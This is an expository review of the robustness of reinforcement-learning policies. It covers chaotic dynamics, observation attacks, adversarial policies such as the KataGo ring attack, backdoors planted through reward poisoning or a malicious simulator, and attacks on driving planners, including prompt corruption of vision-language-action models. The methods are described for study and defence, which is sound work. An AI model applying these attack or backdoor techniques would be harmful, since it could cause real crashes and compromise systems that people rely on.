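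A trick that depends on one exact friction value fails in most of the sampled worlds, so it loses its advantage when the scores are averaged. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected highest score falls or stays the same as the number of sampled worlds grows, which reduces the bias. They use this result to decide when to stop training. Their rule compares a policy's score on a sample of worlds with the best score an optimiser can reach on the same sample. A large gap means the policy depends too much on the worlds it was trained in. On real hardware, policies trained this way balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart with no further training.

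Training with domain randomisation still maximises an average score. If only one simulated run in a thousand has an icy floor, training may produce a policy that performs badly on ice but scores higher on average, just as it selected policy B despite its crashes. A policy trained this way can also fail under a deliberately chosen disturbance.

Randomising within these ranges cannot correct an error that every setting of the simulator shares. When the fish's fluid coefficients vary by 20%, thrust still depends only on tail speed, so the flutter scores well in every sampled version of the simulator. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, consider domain randomisation unlikely to succeed when no setting matches reality. In their test, a robot arm had to push a puck, and a policy transferred directly from simulation failed in all six trials. They then used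 the simulator only to learn varied ways of exploring, collected data with the real arm, and trained the final policy on those data. That policy succeeded in all six trials. The difference is large, although the test covered only one task with six trials per policy.

### Chaos in the closed loop

A policy can score well in a perfectly accurate simulator and still move unpredictably. To measure this, start two copies of a machine in almost the same state and let the same policy control both. Call the gap between their states $d_0$ at the start and $d_t$ after $t$ steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the gap grows:

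$$\lambda_1\approx\frac{\ln d_t-\ln d_0}{t}$$

The exact exponent is the value that this fraction approaches for a vanishingly small starting gap and an ever longer run.

If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the gap shrinks and the two copies end up moving alike. If it is positive, a tiny gap grows roughly as $e^{\lambda_1 t}$. The state has one exponent per dimension. When the largest exponent is positive but their sum is negative, the system is chaotic, and nearby runs separate exponentially but stay within a limited range of motion.

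Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponents of policies from three learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. The seven simulated tasks were moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a simplified cheetah run. They trained each algorithm three times on each task and followed disturbances of size 0.0001 for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. The simulations had no randomness, so any difference between runs came from the starting state.

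SAC and TD3 produced stable motion on the point mass and both pole tasks, while Dreamer V3 produced weakly chaotic motion even on these. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion, even when the walker only had to stand. In one demonstration with SAC, walkers that differed only by 0.0005 degrees in torso angle moved together for about 50 steps and then diverged widely.

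Dreamer V3's exponent for the walking task was 0.161 per step, so a small gap doubles about every four steps. At that rate, a sensor ten times as accurate would extend reliable prediction by only about 14 steps.

A machine can move chaotically and still perform well. Under Dreamer V3, the balanced pole wandered unpredictably within a region that earns high reward, so its score was stable. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward was chaotic too, and a policy with a good average reward could do badly after one small disturbance. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit this sensitivity by repeatedly nudging the machine towards the worst outcomes. They tested random noise rather than such an attack. An attacker who could nudge the machine only once would find the result as hard to predict as the owner does.

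### Attempts to remove the chaos

Young and Pugeault's remedy makes use of the model with which Dreamer V3 predicts the future. During training, the algorithm imagines three possible futures from the same state and adds a penalty for the spread between them. This regularisation had the following effect:

| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
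| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The exponent fell on six tasks but stayed positive on six, so only the point mass became stable. For the walking task, the time for a gap to double rose only from about 4.3 to 4.9 steps. With random noise added to the observations, the regularised policies scored better on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two. One of those two was the standing task, where the exponent had fallen by more than half, so a lower exponent does not guarantee a better score under noise.

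A second study by the same researchers, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), confirmed the chaos on humanoid tasks and traced it partly to the reward. The standard reward for humanoid walking depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy is free to move the limbs in many ways. *GIFT* records 128 runs of a trained policy and picks the one with the highest reward. It then trains the policy further, rewarding it instead for staying close to that run and keeping pace with it.

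With SAC, this cut the exponent for humanoid walking from 0.192 to 0.0034 with no loss of reward, and cut it at least about eightfold on all six tasks. The two researchers also report a roughly tenfold improvement for PPO, another learning algorithm, but their figures show at most a threefold reduction, and an increase on the walker's walking task. PPO had also failed to learn the humanoid tasks in the first place. The researchers warn that the method may work poorly if the machine starts far from the recorded run.

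Other work suggests that learned walking need not be chaotic. Werner, Esteban and colleagues (*HALO*, 2026) studied policies for a hopping robot and a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. They compared the robot's state at one foot strike with its state at the next, and used these data to estimate a region of starting states from which the gait should recover. About 99.9% of the starts they sampled from this region remained stable, compared with about 76% for the humanoid when they sampled from a cruder box of states. A run counted as stable if the robot stayed above a set height, a weaker requirement than two runs converging.

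In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues found negative Lyapunov exponents in trained policies with internal memory, which settled into repeating cycles. Their tasks were mazes and video games, so the result is only weak evidence about robots whose legs strike the ground. In *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024), a crawling four-legged robot with a nine-parameter gait was already stable, and tuning improved its stability measure only from −0.56 to −0.61. Chaos therefore seems to depend on the task, the reward and the kind of policy.

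If an incomplete reward is part of the cause, a reward that covers the whole state should help. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind. They start from a control Lyapunov function, $V$, which is zero at the target state, grows with distance from it, and can always be made to shrink by some available action. Training then minimises a cost that, in its basic form, is

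$$\beta V+\rho\,\max(0,\;\Delta V+\lambda V)$$

The first term penalises distance from the target. The second applies whenever $V$ shrinks by less than a fraction λ in one step. β and ρ are weights. Olkin and colleagues proved that, under the optimal policy, a machine that starts close enough to the target approaches it exponentially fast. They also used such a reward to train a humanoid to walk stably. Their proof assumes that the engineer can find a suitable $V$ and that training finds the exact optimum, but reinforcement learning normally finds only an approximation.

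## Simulated attacks on trained policies

The failures in the previous section required no attacker. Since 2017, researchers have deliberately attacked trained policies, mostly in video games and physics simulators, where a crash does no damage and an attacker can practise for millions of steps. Some attacks corrupt what the policy senses, some confront it with a hostile agent, and some plant a hidden behaviour during training.

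### Observation attacks

In an observation attack, the attacker adds a small disturbance $\delta_t$ to the observation $o_t$ at step $t$, and the policy π chooses its action $a_t$ from the sum:

$$\hat o_t=o_t+\delta_t,\qquad \max_i|\delta_{t,i}|\le\varepsilon,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat o_t)$$

The index $i$ runs over the numbers in the observation, such as pixel values or joint angles, and the attacker can change each one by at most the budget ε. The disturbance changes only the observation, not the machine or its surroundings, so all the harm comes from the actions the policy takes in response. The attacker usually tries to minimise the policy's expected return.

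The attacks of 2017 borrowed the fast gradient sign method from work on image classifiers. The attacker notes the action $a^*$ that the policy would have chosen and defines a loss $L$ that rises as the policy becomes less likely to choose it. The gradient of $L$ gives the effect of each pixel on that loss. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction increases it:

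$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_o L(\pi(o),a^*)\right)$$

A gradient attack changes thousands of pixels so that their small effects all push the policy's decision the same way, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found the gradient attack orders of magnitude more effective than random noise.

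*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested small changes to the input images of policies trained on four Atari games with three learning algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has brightness steps of about 0.004, so a change this small disappears when the image is stored. The attack therefore works only if the attacker alters the image inside the machine, between the camera and the network.

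Attacking every frame is also wasteful, because at many moments the choice of action matters little. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the policy scored its best action much higher than its worst. In five Atari games this did as much damage as attacking every frame, with a quarter as many attacks. They also tried to steer the policy into a chosen state by planning a series of actions that led there and altering each frame so that the policy took the next action in the plan. The policy reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time.

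A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each pixel and comparing the policy's outputs. That takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for a single greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged this too slow to use on a running system. They reduced the work by concentrating on pixels next to those already found to matter, and by computing a disturbance on a few frames and reusing it on the similar frames that followed.

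### An attacker that learns

Most of these attacks try to spoil one decision at a time. But a robot may recover from a wrong action, yet fall because of a slightly poor one two seconds earlier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead looked for the attacker that does the most damage over a whole run.

One method treats the frozen policy as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the disturbance, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. This makes the attacker's task an ordinary Markov decision process, in which an optimal attacker exists under mild conditions and reinforcement learning can search for it. At each training step, the attacking network receives the true state and outputs a disturbance. The program clips the disturbance to the allowed size, runs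 the policy on the disturbed state, and records the reversed reward. After each batch of steps, a standard learning algorithm updates the attacking network.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four standard simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a flat, two-legged "half-cheetah". Each earns reward mainly for moving forward. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs. The column for the best earlier attack refers to Robust Sarsa, which the same group introduced a year earlier.

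| Task | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Best earlier attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the ant's reward by about 7%, while the learned attacker made both the ant and the half-cheetah walk backwards. A test with random noise would therefore have badly underestimated the danger.

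The attacker needs no access to the policy's parameters, but it must practise against the policy many times, know the true state at every step and rewrite each observation before the policy receives it. The attacker is a neural network that only approximates the optimal one, so the policy's true worst-case performance may be lower than the figures in the table.

### Attacking a safe controller from recordings

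In safe reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on dangerous behaviour. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J_r$ among those whose expected safety cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

The cost might count the time steps in which a vehicle speeds or leaves its corridor. A policy that stays within the cost limit in training may still exceed it under attack.

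Earlier attacks of this kind needed the controller's gradients, its internal cost estimates or a written safety specification. The attack that Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* needs just 20 recorded runs of normal, safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task for the attacker to practise in. The attacker never queries the controller while preparing.

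The attacker begins by training a danger score, $\hat c$, and a practice policy, $\hat\pi$, in alternation. The danger score is a network that learns to give low values to observations from the safe recordings and high values to observations from the practice policy's runs. The practice policy learns to earn the task's reward while keeping the danger score low. It later acts as a stand-in for the real controller, whose parameters the attacker does not have. A third network, $f$, uses the recordings to learn to predict the next observation from the present one and an action. During the attack, the attacker looks for the disturbance within the budget that maximises

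$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$$

This expression is the predicted danger score of the next observation when the stand-in acts on disturbed data. The attacker follows its gradient for 25 small steps and passes the disturbed observation to the real controller. After the real machine moves, the search starts again.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks with simulated cars and drones, with runs of up to 300 steps. At the largest budgets they reported, the average number of unsafe steps per run rose from 0.1 to 257 on CarRun, from 0 to 256 on DroneRun, from 1.1 to 125 on CarCircle and from 0.2 to 55 on DroneCircle. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.9, but the average return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who watched only the return would have noticed very little.

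The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. The exceptions were CarRun at its smallest budget and DroneRun at its two smaller ones. The median attack was about as damaging when it used recordings of a different policy for the same task instead of recordings of the controller under attack.

The researchers also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise of the same size. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software passes to the policy, most of which are a compressed form of the camera image. This simulates an attacker with access to the perception software. The researchers did not try to fool the camera itself.

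Their defence study tested six hardened versions of the controllers at a budget of 0.10. The figures are average unsafe steps per run under attack:

| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against attacks that raise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
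| Smoothness penalty, version "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, version "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, version "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Training on attacks or noise helped on CarCircle but hurt on DroneRun. The smoothness penalty, which discourages large changes in action when the observation changes only slightly, helped wherever the controller could still do its job. It also lowered performance without an attack, reducing the return on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553. The DroneRun results leave out the "klmr" version because its return was almost zero. Each cell is based on one trained controller, so some of the differences may come from luck in training.

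Spoiling the recordings before release, by adding noise or random behaviour, had mixed effects on DroneRun, from a sixfold reduction in damage to a 25-fold increase. On DroneCircle it usually reduced the damage, but it also made the recordings far less useful for legitimate training. A policy that imitated the spoiled recordings earned a return of at most 387, compared with 740 for one that imitated the clean recordings.

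### Attacks by another agent

An attacker usually cannot change a robot's internal data directly, but can move around in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether movement alone is enough for an attack. They used published policies for simulated two-player contests in which each player sees the position of its opponent's joints. These policies had been trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, which should have prepared them for a range of tactics.

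The researchers froze one player, the victim, and trained an adversarial policy to beat it. As with the learned observation attacker, the frozen victim became part of the adversary's environment. The adversary maximised its expected return, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It had no access to the victim's parameters. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

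In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker and cross a line. The normal blocker wins 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner falls over without being touched. A blocker that moves at random or lies limp wins less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success.

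Gleave and colleagues investigated how the adversary wins by hiding it from the runner. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position, and the runner then won 99% of games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, the same change made the runner worse, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary therefore wins because seeing it makes the runner fall, even though the runner normally needs to see its opponent to play well.

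The attack's success varied with the game and the players' bodies. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversary again stayed on the ground and beat the typical victim more often than normal opponents did. In humanoid sumo a player loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. The adversary did poorly with four-legged ant bodies. The researchers suspect that an adversary is more dangerous when it controls more of the victim's inputs, since a humanoid's joint positions account for 24 inputs and an ant's only 15. An ant may also be harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

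Further training helped the runner against one adversary at a time. After practising against both the adversary and a normal blocker, it lost only about 10% of games to that adversary, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it. Researchers have since used trained adversaries to look for failures in self-driving cars and in walking robots such as ANYmal.

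Programs that play the board game Go far better than any human have the same kind of weakness as these humanoids, which were much clumsier than people, so the weakness is not limited to unskilled policies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring, often only one move after KataGo first detects the danger. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

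Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, but a new adversary still won 91% of games using a different tactic. After nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, the defender still lost 81% of games to another new adversary, which was trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation. Replacing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. The repairs did increase the computation needed for an attack. The adversary that had won 81% of games won only 4% when the nine-round defender searched eight times as many positions per move. An adversary trained with more computation still won 42% when the defender searched much more deeply.

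### Backdoors

The attacks so far target a finished policy, whereas a backdoor attacker interferes with its training. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, set out the attacker's two objectives. When the trigger appears, the policy should take the attacker's target action $a^+$. When it does not, the policy should perform as well as a clean one. For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, the attacker wants to minimise both

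$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\Pr(a\neq a^+\mid s\text{ with trigger})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,|V_{\text{poisoned}}(s)-V_{\text{clean}}(s)|\,\big]$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ in the normal, untriggered task.

The traditional method poisons the reward. The attacker inserts the trigger, perhaps a small patch in the camera image, into a small share of the training steps. *TooBadRL* (2025) gives the rule for the poisoned reward $r'_t$:

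$$r'_t=\begin{cases}r_h & \text{if the trigger is present and the policy takes the target action}\\ r_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bonus $r_h$ can be set to the highest reward seen early in training, which is large enough to work and still within the task's normal range. Training then pushes the policy towards the highest poisoned return, which it gets by taking the target action when the trigger appears and behaving normally the rest of the time. Normal tests never include the trigger, so the poisoned policy scores well on them, and running more of them does not reveal the attack.

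Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, leaving the user's own program to compute the reward. Rathbun and colleagues showed that whoever writes a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor even without handling rewards. In their attack, called Daze, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the policy then does anything other than the target action, the simulator ignores its commands for a while and carries out random ones, which loses reward in almost any task. If the policy does take the target action, the simulator secretly carries out an ordinary action instead. The policy therefore learns to take the target action when the trigger appears, because doing so avoids the loss of reward. On a real machine, nothing replaces the target action, so a car whose policy outputs "accelerate" will accelerate.

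They proved that, as long as random actions are never the best choice, an optimal policy in the poisoned simulator meets both of the attacker's objectives. They also ran a poisoned policy on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It crossed an intersection safely without the trigger, but accelerated and crashed into another robot when the trigger appeared.

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable a backdoor is on the same kind of robot. Their trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The policy also used a laser scanner, which the patch does not affect, so the same patch came with different scanner readings every time. To handle this, they trained the backdoor on a family of patches from an image generator, varied in size, angle and lighting, and placed them only in the 5% of training steps that most influenced learning. Without the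 patch, the backdoored robot reached its goal without a collision in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. With the patch in view, it carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials, compared with between 21% and 57% for three older backdoor methods.

That behaviour could be a turn, a full stop or driving straight at an obstacle, so 83.5% is not a crash rate. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert altered images into the training data. In their experiment, however, the poisoned steps also trained the policy directly towards the target action, which requires control over the training procedure. The result therefore applies best to a policy supplied ready-made by an untrustworthy source.

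### Does better optimisation increase vulnerability?

The experiments show that a high score gives a policy little protection against attack, but they do not support a general rule that better-optimised policies are easier to attack.

The clearest case is a small grid world in which Zhang and colleagues could compute the best policy exactly, without a neural network or approximation error. The agent walks to a target while avoiding traps, and the attacker can falsely report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. These false reports sent the agent into a trap again and again, and it never reached the target. The policy failed because it was optimal only if its observations were true. The researchers then computed a policy that accounted for the attacker and kept a small memory of past observations and actions. It reached the target almost as well as if there were no attacker.

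In the same work, policies that scored higher without an attack were sometimes more vulnerable. On the half-cheetah, the ordinary policy scored 7,117 without an attack and −660 under the worst one, while a policy trained with a smoothness penalty scored 3,632 and 3,028. On the hopper, the penalised policy scored higher than the ordinary one both without an attack (3,705 against 3,167) and under attack (1,076 against 636). On the ant, a policy with memory that had trained alongside a learned attacker scored only about 6% lower than the ordinary policy without an attack. Under the worst attack, it scored 3,765 and the ordinary policy scored −872.

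Greater strength can also help a policy resist attack. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. When Wang and colleagues raised that number from about 4,000 to 10 million, the adversary still won 72% of games, down from 97%. At the higher setting, KataGo took more than an hour per move even on fast home computers.

Some evidence supports a narrower claim, that a policy running close to a safety limit leaves little room for error. On CarRun, Fan and colleagues also tested controllers trained with a different algorithm to drive more slowly. These had returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the usual controller. They never broke a safety limit at the two smaller attack budgets, and at the largest they averaged 29 to 68 unsafe steps, compared with 257 for the usual controller. Part of the usual controller's higher return came from driving closer to the maximum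 safe speed.

Policies with similar training can also differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker to alter a simulated robot's motor commands, but not its sensor readings. The attacker added a disturbance to each command to steer the robot towards a goal the attacker chose. In the simpler of two tasks, the robot reached the attacker's goal about 11 times per run and its own goal less than once. The harder task used a car-like robot and 20 policies that differed only in their random starting point. The attack worked on some of these policies and hardly at all on others. The policies that most often issued commands at the limits of the permitted range, such as full throttle or full reverse, resisted the attack best.

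One likely reason is that a disturbance cannot push a command past its limit, so half of the possible disturbances have no effect on a command already at the limit. Using such extreme commands may be a weakness when the attacker targets the sensors. If a policy switches between full left and full right, a tiny error in its observation can cause the largest possible change of action. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which smoother policies resisted observation attacks better.

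According to *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), policies that use only extreme commands can compete with ordinary ones on standard simulated tasks. They also coped about as well as ordinary policies when the conditions of the task changed, so their advantage against attacks on the motor commands does not seem to extend to robustness in general. Lee and colleagues warn that constant switching between extremes wears out the parts of a physical machine.

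## Simulated attacks on driving planners

Many recent driving planners choose the top-ranked path from a list of candidates. An attacker can therefore send the car somewhere quite different by making a small change to the camera image, if that change ranks another path first.

### How a planner chooses a path

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four end-to-end driving planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. In each planner, a neural network first turns the camera images into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings as if from above. One or more further networks then use the map to score each candidate path, and the planner sends the highest-scoring path to the tracking controller.

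DiffusionDrive starts with 20 typical driving paths. It adjusts them to the scene in two rounds of denoising, a technique borrowed from image generators, and a single network scores the results. Of the three GTRS planners, GTRS-DP has 4,096 candidate paths, GTRS-Aug has 8,192 and GTRS-Dense has 16,384. GTRS-DP scores each path by how closely it resembles human driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether a path will cause a collision or leave the road.

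Those safety predictions come from networks that use the same map, so an altered image can corrupt them too. None of the four planners checks the chosen path geometrically against the positions of other vehicles before the car follows it.

The attacker has to overcome the margin $m$ between the score of the safe path that would normally win and the score of a dangerous one. Suppose that a change of size $\Delta$ in the map can move any score by at most $L\Delta$. At best, the attacker lowers the safe score and raises the dangerous one by that amount, so the dangerous path can win only if

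$$2L\Delta>m$$

This condition is necessary for a switch but not sufficient, although Bouzidi and colleagues present it as sufficient. Because $L$ is an upper limit on the effect of a change, a small margin makes an attack possible but does not guarantee it. The evidence that these planners are vulnerable therefore comes from experiments.

### DERAIL

In DERAIL, an attack published in June 2026, the attacker has white-box access to the planner and controls the front camera's image. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which is hard to notice but large enough to remain when the image is stored.

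Picking the top candidate gives the attacker no gradient to follow, because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same. DERAIL therefore works with a weighted average of all the candidate paths $\tau^{(v)}$, in which higher scores $\ell_v$ carry more weight:

$$\hat\tau=\sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\,\tau^{(v)}$$

As β increases, the average gets closer to the winning path. DERAIL uses the average only to compute the disturbance, and the planner under test still picks a single path.

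Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the forward and sideways positions of waypoint $t$ on a path of $T$ waypoints, and $s_t$ the distance from that waypoint to the next. In 20 small steps, DERAIL adjusts the pixels to increase a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward}&=\frac1T\sum_t x_t-\gamma\sum_t|y_t|\\
\text{sideways}&=\frac1T\sum_t|y_t|+\mu\max_t|y_t|\\
\text{braking}&=-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t s_t+\lambda\sum_t(s_t-s_{t-1})^2
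\end{aligned}$$

The first term favours driving fast and straight ahead, the second favours leaving the lane, and the third favours driving slowly and jerkily. γ, μ and λ are fixed weights. None of the terms refers to other vehicles. The attack causes collisions because a car that drives fast and straight tends to hit obstacles in its path.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested the attack on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and compared it with earlier methods with the same pixel budget. One, the encoder attack, distorts the image network's output as much as possible. Another, DP-Attacker, comes from work on robot arms and maximises the error that the planner was trained to minimise. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

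| Planner | No attack | Encoder attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 16.0 | 17.9 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 11.2 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 25.8 |

A separate test, which measured the contribution of each term, produced higher collision rates. The full attack raised DiffusionDrive's rate from 2.5% to 63.3% and GTRS-Dense's from 6.3% to 48.7%. The rates without an attack also differ from those in the table, so the test evidently used different scenes. The attack may also have been stronger, since its result for GTRS-Aug, 60.8%, matches the one Bouzidi and colleagues report elsewhere for 50 optimisation steps instead of 20.

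In this test, removing the forward term cut the collision rate to 40.5% for DiffusionDrive and 17.7% for GTRS-Dense. Removing the braking term raised GTRS-Dense's rate to 57.0%, presumably because braking counteracts the forward term.

The researchers compared each attack's gradient with the gradient of a separate collision measure to explain why DP-Attacker did less damage. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On two recorded drives, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50, while DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07. Increasing the planner's training error, as DP-Attacker does, was therefore almost unrelated to causing a collision. DP-Attacker still raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 21%, so an attack that isn't optimised for collisions can cause many of them.

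DERAIL's attack success rate was 100% on every planner, but this rate is not very informative because any fall in the driving score counted as a success. By the same measure, a patch of random colours was 100% successful against GTRS-Aug on one drive, even though it did not change the collision rate there.

The collision rates are a limited measure because the planner produces only one path in each scene, and a simulated car follows it to the end. Bouzidi and colleagues call this a closed-loop evaluation, but the planner never receives a second image, so it cannot correct the path or make it worse.

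On a road, the attacker would have to break into the link between camera and planner. Computing a new disturbance takes one to two seconds per image, too slow for a planner that runs several times a second. A fixed pattern, prepared in advance and added to every image, avoids the delay. On one set of drives, the fixed pattern raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%, compared with 44.3% when a new disturbance was computed for each image. It raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate only from 11.1% to 15.2%.

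The attacker also needs the parameters of the right planner. A pattern optimised for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. Within the GTRS family, however, a pattern optimised for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%.

An attacker could use an adversarial patch without hacking into the car. The researchers digitally pasted a coloured patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away, at half the vehicle's height and width in the image. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, and GTRS-Dense's from 0.7% to 2.9%. They optimised a patch for each drive and tested it on the same scenes, so the results overstate the attack's effectiveness. They didn't test a printed patch, which would also have to work in changing light.

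### Planners that write out their reasoning

Some newer planners write a short explanation, such as "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", before they output a path. These planners are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) attacked two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

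In a black-box attack, the researchers corrupted the written prompt but not the camera images. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and altered characters.

In the open-loop test, the attacker could try up to 100 corrupted prompts on each of 195 recorded samples and needed only one to work. A language model judged whether the explanation had changed in the object it mentioned, that object's relation to the car, the implied risk or the planned action. The attack succeeded on 76% to 89% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 43% to 63% for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which of these the attacker targeted. The path was harder to change, and its error grew by more than a metre on only 34% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5.

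Alpamayo 1's written explanation and its path often changed independently under attack. The collision rate fell slightly when an attack changed the explanation, compared with the same samples under a clean prompt, but rose by 5.8 percentage points to 15.6% when an attack changed the path. An operator who monitored only the explanation could therefore raise false alarms and still miss a dangerous path.

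The wording of the prompt mattered less than the corruption. Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect on Alpamayo 1's explanations, and the model's path error was slightly lower with them than with a neutral prompt. Longer prompts gave the attacker more to corrupt, and the success rate against Alpamayo 1's path rose from 15% with a 12-token prompt to 53% with a 51-token one (a token is a word or part of a word).

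The closed-loop test used 50 simulated clips. The model received one randomly corrupted prompt at each step, and the attacker could not search for a more effective one. The attack counted as successful if the car was more than 0.5 metres farther from the recorded path than in a clean run for several consecutive steps. This happened in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. With a threshold of 3 metres, the figures were 32% and 20%. The simulator is partly random, and subtracting a single clean run does not remove that randomness, so some of the smaller shifts may not be caused by the attack.

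**Few of these shifts ended in a crash.** Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions than in the clean runs. Alpamayo 1.5 was less affected, but it left the road so often without an attack that it did so less often under some corrupted prompts.

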